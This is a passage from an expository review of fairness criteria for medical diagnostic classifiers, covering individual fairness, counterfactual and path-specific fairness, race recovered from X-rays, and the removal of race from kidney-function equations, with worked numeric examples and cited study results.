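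The way doctors choose thresholds provides a better defense of them. A threshold of 58% is right if the harm of treating a healthy patient is 1.38 times the benefit *B* of treating an ill one. Treatment then gives the patient at 60% an expected gain of about 5% of *B*, and would give the patient at 55% an expected loss of about 7% of *B*. The two patients receive opposite decisions, but for each the expected difference between being treated and not being treated is small. This defense fails if a hospital sets the threshold by the number of beds it has, because a patient just below the threshold may then lose a great deal by not being treated.

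### Three measures of similarity

The condition doesn't constrain a classifier until someone chooses the distance *d*. Suppose a man and a woman of the same age arrive at an emergency department with identical chest pain, heart tracings and blood results. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 20% of the men and 10% of the women who arrive there with chest pain are having a heart attack, and that in both sexes the shared findings are three times as common with a heart attack as without one. The findings then triple the odds of a heart attack. The man's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a risk of 43%, and the woman's rise from 1:9 to 1:3, a risk of 25%.

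The table shows whether individual fairness with *L* = 1 holds for a classifier that gives the two patients these scores and for one that gives both 34%.

| Measure of similarity | Distance | Scores of 43% and 25% | 34% for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and findings | 0 | Unfair | Fair |
| Estimated risk | 0.18 | Fair | Fair |
| Need for care, if both are having a heart attack | 0 | Unfair | Fair |
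| Need for care, if only the man is | 1 | Fair | Fair |

Measuring similarity by symptoms and findings forces the classifier to give the man and the woman the same score, despite a real difference in risk. This has some appeal, since she presented exactly the same evidence as he did. But if equal numbers of such men and women arrive, the shared score that is right on average is 34%, which is 9 points too low for the men and 9 too high for the women. At a threshold of 40%, the classifier would stop flagging the men, although 43% of them are having a heart attack.

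Estimated risk avoids this problem, but the estimate must come from outside the classifier. If *d* were the difference between the classifier's own scores, both sides of the condition would be equal and every classifier would pass. An outside estimate based on recorded diagnoses can also be wrong. Suppose doctors have missed half of all heart attacks in women. The true starting risk is then 20% for both sexes, and this man and this woman both have a 43% risk. Their estimated risks still differ by 0.18, so a classifier that underestimates her risk by 0.18 looks fair.

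When patients are compared by risk, the choice of outcome also matters. Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko (2021), in *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, describe a program from the 1990s that decided which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital by predicting their risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often, so the program recommended sending them home. According to Fletcher and colleagues, these patients had died less often because they were used to breathing problems and sought care sooner, but they were more prone to complications. A patient with asthma therefore resembled a patient with mild pneumonia in predicted risk of death but had a much greater need for care.

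Need is arguably what doctors care about most, but nobody knows it when the classifier runs. Measuring similarity by need is also too strict. If need means having the disease, all ill patients are at distance 0 from each other and must get the same score. Patients with the same record also get the same score, but some turn out to be ill and others healthy, so the classifier could meet this requirement only by giving everyone the same score. Equalized odds is a related but weaker requirement, because it compares ill patients only on average.

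Estimated risk is the most workable of these measures for a diagnostic score, provided that someone checks the recorded diagnoses. It requires little beyond accuracy, since a score equal to the true risk always satisfies the condition with *L* = 1. Counterfactual fairness can be seen as a special case in which the measure sets the distance between a patient and the same patient with another race or sex to 0.

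### Whether similar treatment is enough

A score of 34% for both patients passes under every measure in the table, even though it is wrong for both. Fleisher objects on these grounds that similar treatment is not sufficient for fairness. His examples are a university admissions system that rejects every applicant and a program that adds the same large amount to everyone's predicted risk of reoffending. The medical equivalents would be a classifier that never flags anyone with chest pain and one that adds 20 points to every patient's risk. Neither increases the difference between any two patients' predictions, so both satisfy the condition.

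One reply is that such systems are harmful or inaccurate but not unfair. Fleisher answers that fairness usually requires a justification that the people affected could accept. Fleisher also argues that a capable applicant who called their rejection unfair would be using the word correctly.

Dwork and colleagues have a stronger reply. They already note that treating everyone identically satisfies their condition, so they never use the condition alone. Their method picks the classifier with the lowest loss among those that satisfy it. That classifier would flag nobody only if missed heart attacks added very little to the loss, as they might for a company that pays for the treatment. This protects patients in practice, but Fleisher's point still holds, because the protection comes from the loss and not from the definition of fairness.

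In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) considers a converse condition, that dissimilar people must receive dissimilar predictions. This would rule out the classifier that flags nobody. It would not rule out adding 20 points to every score, because the differences between scores stay the same, but a calibration check would reveal the change. Individual fairness is therefore at most one requirement among several, and Xu and colleagues also advise against judging an algorithm by it alone.

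The condition also treats both patients in a pair alike, so a violation does not show which of them was treated unfairly. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* proposes ranking the possible decisions from better to worse, so that unfairness has a direction. In the chest pain case, a score that is too low is harmful because it can delay treatment. For a patient facing an unnecessary operation, the harm comes from a score that is too high. Knowing the direction also makes it possible to add up the harm to individuals and see how it is distributed across subgroups.

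### Where the measure comes from

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organization to supply the similarity measure, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. Their medical example was AALIM, a cardiology project that searched heart ultrasound videos, heart sounds, ECGs and doctors' reports for past patients similar to a new one. They noted that AALIM did not yet provide the kind of distance measure their method needs.

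Later researchers have tried to learn the measure from expert judgments. According to Fleisher, Ilvento asks people whether two individuals are relevantly similar and builds a distance from the answers, while Mukherjee and colleagues use groups of similar examples that people picked by hand. The hope is that experts can recognize similar cases even if they cannot state a rule.

Fleisher objects that the measure can then contain the bias it is meant to detect. Averaging over many experts removes random error but not an error they share. If some cardiologists overestimate the distance between the man and the woman and others underestimate it, the average may be about right. But if they all consider chest pain less alarming in a woman, the average will place her too far from the man, and a classifier that treats her symptoms as less serious will pass the fairness test.

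Fleisher does not reject expert judgment, since all ethical reasoning relies on human judgment at some point. Philosophers check their intuitions about cases against general principles, and developers can similarly check a learned similarity measure against group statistics, which may reveal a bias that no single comparison shows. In medicine, they can also compare the experts' judgments with patients' later outcomes, as long as those outcomes do not depend on the same doctors' diagnoses.

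Learning the measure from data alone has its own problems. Eva considers using a second algorithm to find the characteristics that best predict the outcome and weight them accordingly. Someone must then check that this algorithm is fair, and applying the Lipschitz condition to it would require yet another measure. Equally accurate models can also rely on different characteristics. One might use mainly age and the ECG and another mainly blood results, so the same two patients could be close under one model and far apart under the other, with no difference in accuracy to help choose between them.

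Fleisher also objects that defining a similarity measure requires moral judgments, whatever the measure's source. For example, whoever defines the distance between two patients with chest pain must decide whether sex may count as a difference. He adds that some values have no common scale, in which case no single number can express how similar two people are.

Eva concludes that it is better to compare groups, because prevalence readily measures how similar they are. Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference in prevalence. The made-up population satisfies it, since both differences are 10 points. But swapping the scores of a very sick and a healthy patient in the same group would leave the averages unchanged. Eva replies that other group measures would detect such swaps if there were many of them, but a single swap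 could still go undetected.

Individual and group fairness are closer than this dispute suggests. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition also limits the gap in flag rates between groups. The limit is the Earthmover distance, the smallest average distance that one group's patients would have to move to match the other group's. With risk as the measure and *L* = 1, this distance is 0.10 in the made-up population, so flag rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that both kinds of fairness reflect the same moral concerns and do not conflict in principle. The chest pain case supports this view. The choice between the measures depends on whether a difference in risk between men and women justifies a difference in scores, and so does the choice between calibration and equalized odds.

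### Use in health research

Health researchers have done little with the definition so far. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *Algorithmic individual fairness and healthcare*, searched four databases for work published from 2013 to November 2024. They kept 32 papers from 2,498 records and seven further articles, and only six of the 32 concerned health care. Two of the six mainly make arguments, one about clinical trials and the other about the outcomes that medical models predict. Another reports interviews with twelve people about programs that predict child maltreatment, many of whom were skeptical of comparing individuals.

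The other three used patient data to study survival times, deaths within 30 days of infection with the antibiotic-resistant bacterium MRSA, and the estimation of fetal age from brain scans. None tested a classifier that diagnoses disease.

The survival study, by Rahman and Purushotham, built on work by Keya and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues describe both. Keya and colleagues were interested in ranking people by need on waiting lists for Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much each item in a record raises or lowers the rate at which an event such as death occurs. To its training objective they added a penalty for differences in predicted rates between people with similar records. Rahman and Purushotham applied the penalty to predicted survival probabilities instead, so that it would also work with other survival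 models. In three healthcare datasets, their method significantly reduced the differences in predicted survival between individuals, and its accuracy remained competitive with that of standard models.

That is encouraging about the trade-off individual fairness requires, but training had penalized these differences, so a reduction was to be expected. Whether it made the predictions fairer depends on how similarity between patients is measured. Keya and colleagues used Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each item of the record. By this measure, a 60-year-old with a normal creatinine level of 1 mg/dL is at distance 10 from a 70-year-old with the same level, but only 3 from another 60-year-old with a level of 4, a sign of severe kidney disease. Putting all items on a common scale removes the effect of the units but still gives a trivial item as much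 weight as a vital one.

Researchers who only want to audit a classifier can use the consistency index of Zemel and colleagues, which Anderson and Visweswaran also describe. It compares each patient's prediction with the average prediction for the patients with the most similar records. If the classifier flags a patient but only two of the five nearest neighbors, the gap is 0.6. The index is 1 minus the average gap over all patients. Because the index compares only close neighbors, it can miss a sharp cutoff. In the made-up population with a threshold of 58%, every patient at 55% has 99 others with the same risk, none flagged. If similarity is measured by risk and the index uses five neighbors, it is a perfect 1, as it would be for a classifier that flagged nobody.

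## Counterfactual fairness and the same patient with another race or sex

Individual fairness needs a measure of how similar any two patients are, but counterfactual fairness only compares a patient with a hypothetical version of the same patient with another race or sex. A prediction is fair if it would be the same for both. Race or sex may have affected much of the patient's record, so working out what the hypothetical patient's record would contain is difficult and requires a causal model.

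### Causal models

A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and how. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) gives an example in which a patient's age affects the severity of a disease. Severity then affects survival, both directly and through the treatment that doctors choose. Giving every patient the same treatment would isolate the direct effect of severity.

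Each variable that the model explains has a structural equation, which calculates it from its causes and from unexplained background factors. To change a variable, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and recomputes everything that variable affects. This differs from selecting patients who already have that value. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to severe cases, patients on the drug may die more often than others even though it saves lives.

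Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025) distinguish three levels of question in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*. The first concerns association (how often do patients on a drug die?), the second intervention (how many would die if everyone took it?) and the third counterfactuals (would this patient, who took it and died, have lived without it?). Data that answer questions at one level cannot answer those at a higher level without further causal assumptions. Standard classifiers learn associations, but counterfactual fairness is a condition at the third level.

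### The definition and its three steps

The definition comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Write *A* for the sensitive attribute, *X* for the rest of the record, *S*₁ for the score a patient would get with *A* = 1 and *S*₀ for the score the same patient would get with *A* = 0. The classifier is counterfactually fair if

P(*S*₁ = *s* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*S*₀ = *s* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*), for every score *s* and every record (*x*, *a*).

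One of the two scores is the patient's actual score, and the other takes three steps to calculate:

1. Infer the patient's background factors from the record.
2. Change the sensitive attribute.
3. Recompute everything the attribute affects, and then the prediction.

Suppose a classifier predicts lung disease from exposure to air pollution, and patients in group 1 (*A* = 1) live in more polluted neighborhoods than patients in group 0 (*A* = 0). Exposure is *X* = *U* + 2*A*, where *U* stands for all other influences on it, such as the patient's job. The predicted risk is 0.05 + 0.05*X*. A patient in group 1 with an exposure of 4 has a predicted risk of 25%. Their *U* is 4 − 2 = 2, so in group 0 their exposure would have been 2 and their predicted risk 15%. Because the two predictions differ, the classifier is counterfactually unfair, even though its formula does not contain *A*.

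Leaving race out of a clinical equation therefore does not make the equation counterfactually fair. Xu and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as requiring an unchanged prediction when the attribute is flipped. Recomputing the exposure in the third step also matters, because if one flipped only *A* and left the exposure at 4, the prediction would be 25% both times and the classifier would seem fair.

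At a threshold of 20%, the classifier would flag this patient in group 1 but not in group 0. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two rates that measure how common such cases are across a dataset. The first is the share of flagged patients who would lose their flag if the attribute changed, and the second is the share of unflagged patients who would gain one.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is fair if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect. In the example, any score based on *U* alone is fair, but it can still differ between two patients with the same exposure. A patient in group 0 with an exposure of 4 has a *U* of 4 and would get a higher score than the patient in group 1, whose exposure is also 4 but whose *U* is 2. This can happen because the definition compares patients with their own counterfactual versions, not with other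 people who have the same record.

Counterfactual fairness also protects individual patients from discrimination that cancels out in an average. Kusner and colleagues point out that a classifier could discriminate strongly against half of the patients and strongly in favor of the other half, so that changing the attribute had no effect on average.

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex affected all these scores, so they could not use them directly. One fair model inferred a hidden variable, "knowledge", from the scores. Another used only the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The typical error was 0.873 for a model with all the data, 0.894 for a model without race and sex, 0.929 for the "knowledge" model and 0.918 for the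 other fair model. The model without race and sex still changed its predictions when the researchers changed a student's race in the causal model.

### Biased records and real differences in risk

Whether a score based on *U* is good for patients depends on what the attribute affects. Suppose that *X* is a medical device's reading instead of exposure to pollution, that the device reads 2 units too high for patients in group 1, and that the disease depends on the true value *U*. The patient with a reading of 4 has a true value of 2 and a true risk of 15%. The original classifier overestimates this risk. A score of 0.05 + 0.05*U* corrects the error, so counterfactual fairness makes the prediction more accurate in this example.

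If pollution causes the disease, the same correction does harm. The patient has breathed the polluted air, and their true risk is 25%. If the two groups are the same size, the score based on *U* that best fits the outcomes is 0.10 + 0.05*U*, which gives this patient a risk of 20%. That is 5 percentage points too low for them and 5 too high for a patient in group 0 with the same *U*. A developer cannot tell from the equation *X* = *U* + 2*A* which of the two situations applies.

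Kusner and colleagues would not consider the original classifier fair just because it is accurate. In one of their examples, prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of a group, who then default on loans more often. A lender who correctly predicts these defaults penalizes people for a disadvantage that others imposed on them, so Kusner and colleagues would base the decision on factors that group membership does not affect. This is reasonable for loans, where a high predicted risk leads to a refusal, but in diagnosis it usually leads to care. The patient may have been exposed because of unjust housing segregation, but lowering the score would harm them further by delaying their diagnosis.

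The problem is clearest for diseases that sex helps to cause. Multiple sclerosis is more common in women, and a counterfactually fair classifier would have to ignore every effect of being female on the risk. *SPARC* (2024) calls removing all of an attribute's influence too restrictive when the attribute can legitimately affect the true outcome. *Toward universal representations of the living* would keep predictions stable only under changes that don't alter the patient's biology. That helps when a device is biased or a record is poorly kept, but someone must still decide what counts as biology. For example, pollution damages the lungs, but people are unequally exposed to it for social reasons.

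### A version that takes the outcome into account

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, adapted the definition to medicine. Their criterion, individual equalized counterfactual odds, requires equal predictions only when the patient and the counterfactual patient have the same outcome. With *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ for the outcomes the patient would have under the two values of the attribute, it requires

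P(*S*₁ = *s* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*, *Y*₁ = *y*) = P(*S*₀ = *s* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*, *Y*₀ = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

Among 100 patients in group 1 with an exposure of 4, 25 are ill, and 15 would have been ill in group 0. If extra pollution never prevents the disease, 15 of the patients would be ill in either group, 75 would be healthy in either group, and 10 are ill only because of their additional exposure. The criterion lets the prediction change for those 10, so a perfect classifier satisfies it, although it fails the original definition.

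An exact risk score still fails the new criterion, because it falls from 25% to 15% for all 100 patients when the record can't show which 10 would not have had the disease. Equalized odds has the same limitation. A perfect classifier always satisfies it, but the exact scores in the made-up population did not.

Pfohl and colleagues tested their criterion on the records of 129,633 adults who spent more than 24 hours in hospital at Stanford from 2010 onward. At the end of the day of admission, the models used 368,117 yes-or-no items, such as past diagnoses and prescriptions, to predict two outcomes. These were a stay of at least seven days (20.1% of patients) and death in hospital (2.3%). The sensitive attributes were race or ethnicity, gender and age.

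Real records contain no counterfactual patients, so Pfohl and colleagues generated them with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a set of hidden numbers and learns to rebuild the record from them. They assumed that the hidden numbers and the sensitive attribute together cause everything in the record as well as the outcome. This let them rebuild a patient's record and outcome with a different race. They trained classifiers to predict the outcomes of both real and generated patients, and added a penalty whenever a patient and their counterfactual version had the same outcome but different predictions.

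In the race and ethnicity results below, "disparity" is the average squared difference between the log-odds of the two predictions in pairs with matching outcomes.

| Model | Long stay: AUC | Long stay: disparity | Death: AUC | Death: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.851 | not reported | 0.893 | not reported |
| Counterfactual training, no penalty | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
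| Counterfactual training, strongest penalty | 0.843 | 0.00002 | 0.800 | 0.000001 |

Without the penalty, changing a Black patient's race to any other lowered the average predicted chance of a long stay, even when the outcome stayed the same. The penalty almost eliminated this disparity without lowering AUC any further. For predicting deaths, the penalty lowered AUC much more, but those AUC figures are less certain because only about 300 deaths were expected among the roughly 13,000 test patients.

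The reductions in disparity are weaker evidence than they look, because Pfohl and colleagues measured them on counterfactual patients from the same kind of model that produced the training pairs. They warn that the causal assumptions cannot be tested. A generated population can match the real one in every observable respect and still come from a wrong causal model, so a classifier that seems fair on generated patients may be unfair to real ones.

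If illness in one world were independent of illness in the other, about 4 of the 100 patients exposed to pollution would be ill in both worlds and 64 would be healthy in both, so outcomes would match for 68 patients instead of 90. Both assumptions imply that 25% are ill in group 1 and that 15% would be ill in group 0, so data on real patients cannot show which assumption is correct.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work. Infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, even if researchers can experiment on every variable. They treat causal models as provisional and suggest making predictions approximately fair under several competing models at once. This protects patients against a wrong choice among those models, but not if all of them are wrong.

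### Fair and unfair paths

Another remedy is to forbid only some of the attribute's effects. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of admissions at Berkeley, which rejected women more often than men overall because women applied to more competitive departments. The survey does not regard an effect through the choice of department as unfair. Path-specific counterfactual fairness requires the prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes only along the unfair paths. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes how to calculate the prediction after such a change, by passing the new value of the attribute along the unfair arrows of the causal diagram and the actual value along all the others.

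Suppose the lung disease score also adds 2 points for each earlier visit to a specialist, and that patients in group 1 have poorer access to care, so they have made 3 fewer visits than they would have in group 0. A patient in group 1 with an exposure of 4 and one visit has a score of 27%.

| What changes | Exposure | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1 | 27% |
| Everything that group membership affects | 2 | 4 | 23% |
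| Only the effect on visits | 4 | 4 | 33% |

In the full counterfactual, belonging to group 1 appears to raise the patient's score by 4 points. The path-specific counterfactual shows that poor access to care lowers it by 6 points. The score underestimates this patient's need, and the full counterfactual hides this because pollution raises the score by more than poor access lowers it.

*A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (2026) argues that evaluations of fairness in healthcare should rely on this approach, and proposes a causal diagram that separates clinical features from healthcare use. It also notes that the approach can be hard to apply because developers need expert knowledge to draw the diagram, the data may be insufficient to estimate the effects, and the calculations can become unstable when records contain many variables.

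Even a correct diagram does not show which paths are unfair, so a hospital must make that moral judgment itself, much as it must choose a similarity measure for individual fairness. *SPARC* treats the direct effect of the attribute on the prediction as unfair and allows effects through other variables, but in the example the unfair effect is the one through visits.

Correcting an unfair path can also discard useful information. According to *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), a method by Nabi and Shpitser averages over the variables on the unfair path, so it ignores the individual's own values. Here, it would treat every patient as having the average number of visits. Adding 3 visits for each patient in group 1 would preserve the differences between those patients, but the correction is only valid if the estimate of 3 is right.

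### Whether race can be changed

All these versions assume that "the same patient with another race" has a definite meaning. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, question this with the example of Bob, a Black defendant whom a judge or an algorithm rates as high-risk. If Bob were white, would only his parents be white, or his grandparents too? Would he have had the same neighborhood, schooling and income? The same questions arise for a patient with high blood pressure. Each possible life history could give that patient a different blood pressure, and the definition does not specify which history to use. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real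 one.

Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They regard a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. They argue that people can call unequal treatment unfair only if they accept that race leads to it through some chain of causes.

That is a good reason to keep talking about race as a cause, but it leaves open which changes a developer should include. One option is to change only how others perceive a person's race. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, mention experiments that change the name on a job application. Researchers can similarly change the race stated in a patient's record. This change is well defined, but it can't be used to study effects that began earlier, such as those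 from years of exposure to pollution.

### When fair policies serve nobody's aims

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if the causal model is correct. They consider a university with limited places and decision-makers who all want more graduates but differ in how much they value diversity. They prove that, for almost every possible population, if an admissions policy satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness, all these decision-makers would prefer some other policy that produces more graduates and a more diverse student body.

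A medical version might have 800 patients at risk of lung disease, with 100 in each group at each value of *U* from 1 to 4. As before, exposure *X* is *U* + 2*A* and the true risk is 0.05 + 0.05*X*. Risk therefore ranges from 20% to 35% in group 1 and from 10% to 25% in group 0. A hospital can offer an early scan to 200 of them.

| Who gets a scan | Counterfactually fair? | Scans for group 1 | Ill patients scanned |
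|---|---|---|---|
| 200 patients chosen by lottery | Yes | 100 | 45 |
| Patients with the highest *U* | Yes | 100 | 60 |
| Patients with the highest risk | No | 200 | 65 |

A hospital that wants to find disease and help the group with more pollution would prefer the last policy for both reasons. Someone who thinks each group should get an equal share of the scans would disagree, and the theorem does not cover that preference. The theorem also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. If doctors had missed many cases in group 0, the policy that seemed to find the most disease might not actually find the most.

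In the university example of Nilforoshan and colleagues, with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, counterfactual fairness led to a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance of admission. Fairness requires the highest chance that any applicant has to equal the average chance over all the test scores that this applicant might have had with another race. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group with one of those scores must have the same chance. If any score could have turned into any other, this includes the whole group, and the same argument then extends to all applicants. If the applicant's age, which race does not affect, were added, the university could select by age but still not by test score.

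This argument does not depend on a limited number of places, so it also matters for diagnosis. If a change of race could turn any test result into any other, a fair classifier could not use the result at all. The lung example avoids this problem because group membership always changes exposure by exactly 2, so *U* can be recovered. Race seems unlikely to change every patient's exposure by the same amount, and Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such constant effects the exception in practice. They prefer to choose policies by their expected consequences, which also requires causal reasoning but does not restrict the policies in advance.

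### When counterfactual and group fairness coincide

Counterfactual fairness is a condition on individuals, but it can imply equal rates across groups. If *U* has the same distribution in both groups, any score based on *U* alone does too, so the classifier flags the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two definitions are practically equivalent, because every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity and a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this.

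The need for a modification shows that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity differ. The classifier that flags the sickest patients in one group and random patients in the other satisfies demographic parity, but many of its decisions would change if the patient belonged to the other group. A classifier can also be counterfactually fair without satisfying demographic parity, for example if patients in group 1 are more likely to have dangerous jobs for reasons other than their group membership. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people with the same background factors.

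Anthis and Veitch show that the matching group condition depends on how the attribute became associated with the recorded disease. They prove an equivalence for three sources of bias. The lab test example below is theirs, and the other two adapt their examples about crime and loans to medicine.

| Source of bias | Medical example | Equivalent group condition |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the recorded outcome | Doctors overlook the disease more often in one group | Demographic parity |
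| Selection by outcome | Ill patients and richer patients are more likely to have the lab tests that supply the data | Equalized odds |
| Selection by predictors | Symptoms and group membership both affect who visits the clinic that supplies the data | Calibration |

The first row gives a reason to compare flag rates where doctors may have missed cases, provided the disease is really equally common in both groups.

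Anthis and Veitch tested their results on census income data, adding an artificial sensitive attribute and each of the three biases in turn. When the recorded outcome contained errors, the counterfactually fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). Its flag rates differed between the groups by only 0.05 percentage points, but its equalized-odds gap was 9 points. With selection by outcome, it was again slightly more accurate on unbiased data, and with selection by predictors, the two were practically equal in accuracy. Counterfactual fairness may therefore appear to reduce accuracy only because the test data contain the same bias as the training data.

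These equivalences require the association between the attribute and the outcome to be "purely spurious", which excludes cases where the attribute affects the disease, such as sex and multiple sclerosis or pollution and lung disease. They also assume that nothing else influences both the attribute and the rest of the data. That is plausible for race in a medical record, but less so for the visible signs of sex in an image.

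### A conflict found in face photographs

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, found that an image classifier can satisfy counterfactual fairness without satisfying group fairness. They trained classifiers to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, not medical images. To test counterfactual fairness, they used an image-editing model to make men look like women and women look like men by changing features such as facial hair and jawline. Five people checked the edited photographs, and the researchers kept 230 of 720.

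Counterfactual disparity is the percentage of photographs for which the edit changed the classifier's answer. The equalized-odds gap is the largest difference between men and women in how often the classifier gave a particular answer for people with the same true hair color. The table also shows how often the answer changed when the researchers edited only hair length.

| Training method | Counterfactual disparity | Equalized-odds gap | Answers changed by hair length |
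|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.26% | 47.10 points | 15.27% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.53% | 51.01 points | 20.37% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.44% | 13.23 points | 10.85% |

Counterfactual pairing penalizes the classifier for treating the original and the edited photograph differently. It cut the counterfactual disparity by three quarters, but the equalized-odds gap grew. On a second set of photographs, used for smile recognition, the disparity fell from 18.06% to 9.20% and the equalized-odds gap rose from 7.66 to 8.74 points.

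Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which are correlated with sex but not caused by the facial features they edited. A classifier that can no longer use the jawline may rely more on long hair, and editing the jawline does not reveal this. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, trains a new classifier to match a standard classifier's average output on both versions of each photograph. The standard classifier depended less on hair length, and the new one depended on it even less. The new classifier's accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 95.5% for the standard one.

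Medical images may contain similar clues. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a diagnostic model uses visual features as indicators of a sensitive attribute that has no causal connection with the disease. For example, if men and women tended to visit different clinics, the marks left by each clinic's scanner could indicate a patient's sex, as hair length does. A classifier trained to ignore the anatomical signs of sex might then rely more on the scanner marks, and changing the patient's apparent sex in the image would not reveal this reliance.

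## Whether a classifier should use race or sex as an input

The simplest way to stop a classifier from treating patients differently by race or sex is to leave both out of its inputs. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. A classifier satisfies it if the score depends only on the rest of the record, *X*, and not on the sensitive attribute *A*:

*S* = *f*(*X*).

Two patients who differ only in recorded race then always get the same score.

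Counterfactual fairness also accounts for how race has affected the rest of the record, so it can require race as an input, which is not allowed under unawareness. In the pollution example, the fair score depends on *U* = *X* − 2*A*, and calculating *U* requires the patient's group, *A*.

### Race recovered from X-rays

Leaving race out achieves little if the other inputs reveal it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which radiologists generally think impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

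Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out which features the networks were using, mostly without success. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. One ninth of a chest X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole image. The networks also recognized race in filtered images that the radiologists on the team could not identify as X-rays. A developer therefore cannot simply crop or blur race out of an image, and they conclude that "colorblind" models may be impossible in medical imaging.

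These networks were trained to identify race, so the experiments do not prove that a network trained to find pneumonia uses race. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that such networks do, but acknowledge that their study established no new disparities. The result may not extend to every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models identified age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but did much worse on race, and their race predictions did not generalize well to other institutions.

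A hospital can leave race out of a classifier's inputs and still keep it in its records. Gichoya and colleagues recommend including self-reported race in imaging datasets where possible, because without it nobody can compare a classifier's accuracy across races.

In a formula with only a few inputs, removing race has a clear effect, and medicine has tried this on a large scale.

### Kidney function

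Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood, measured in milliliters per minute and adjusted to a standard body size. A GFR that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

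The 1999 MDRD equation, which estimates glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of kidney function, multiplied the estimate by 1.212 for Black patients, according to Yap, Prysyazhnyuk and colleagues (2021) in *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation to Estimate GFR*. Its 2009 successor used a smaller coefficient, and removing it lowers a Black patient's estimate by about 14%, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*. Both equations included a race coefficient because earlier studies had found higher creatinine levels in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR.

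The 2021 equation has no race term. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the formula, which for creatinine levels above *κ* is

GFR = 142 × (creatinine / *κ*)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 if female,

where *κ* is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL, the result is 58. The 2009 equation gave 63 if he was Black and 54 if he was not, so only the non-Black man fell below the threshold for kidney disease. Now both do.

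*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya et al., 2021) tested the equations on 4,050 people with a directly measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error in each group.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, coefficient deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
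| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |

Removing race more than doubled the gap in error between Black patients and everyone else. Fitting a new equation moved about half of the error from Black patients to the other group but did not narrow the gap. Inker and colleagues also varied the proportion of Black participants in the data used to fit the equation, which changed the error in each group but not the gap between them. A developer who has only creatinine, age and sex can therefore shift error from one group to the other, but cannot make the two groups' errors equal.

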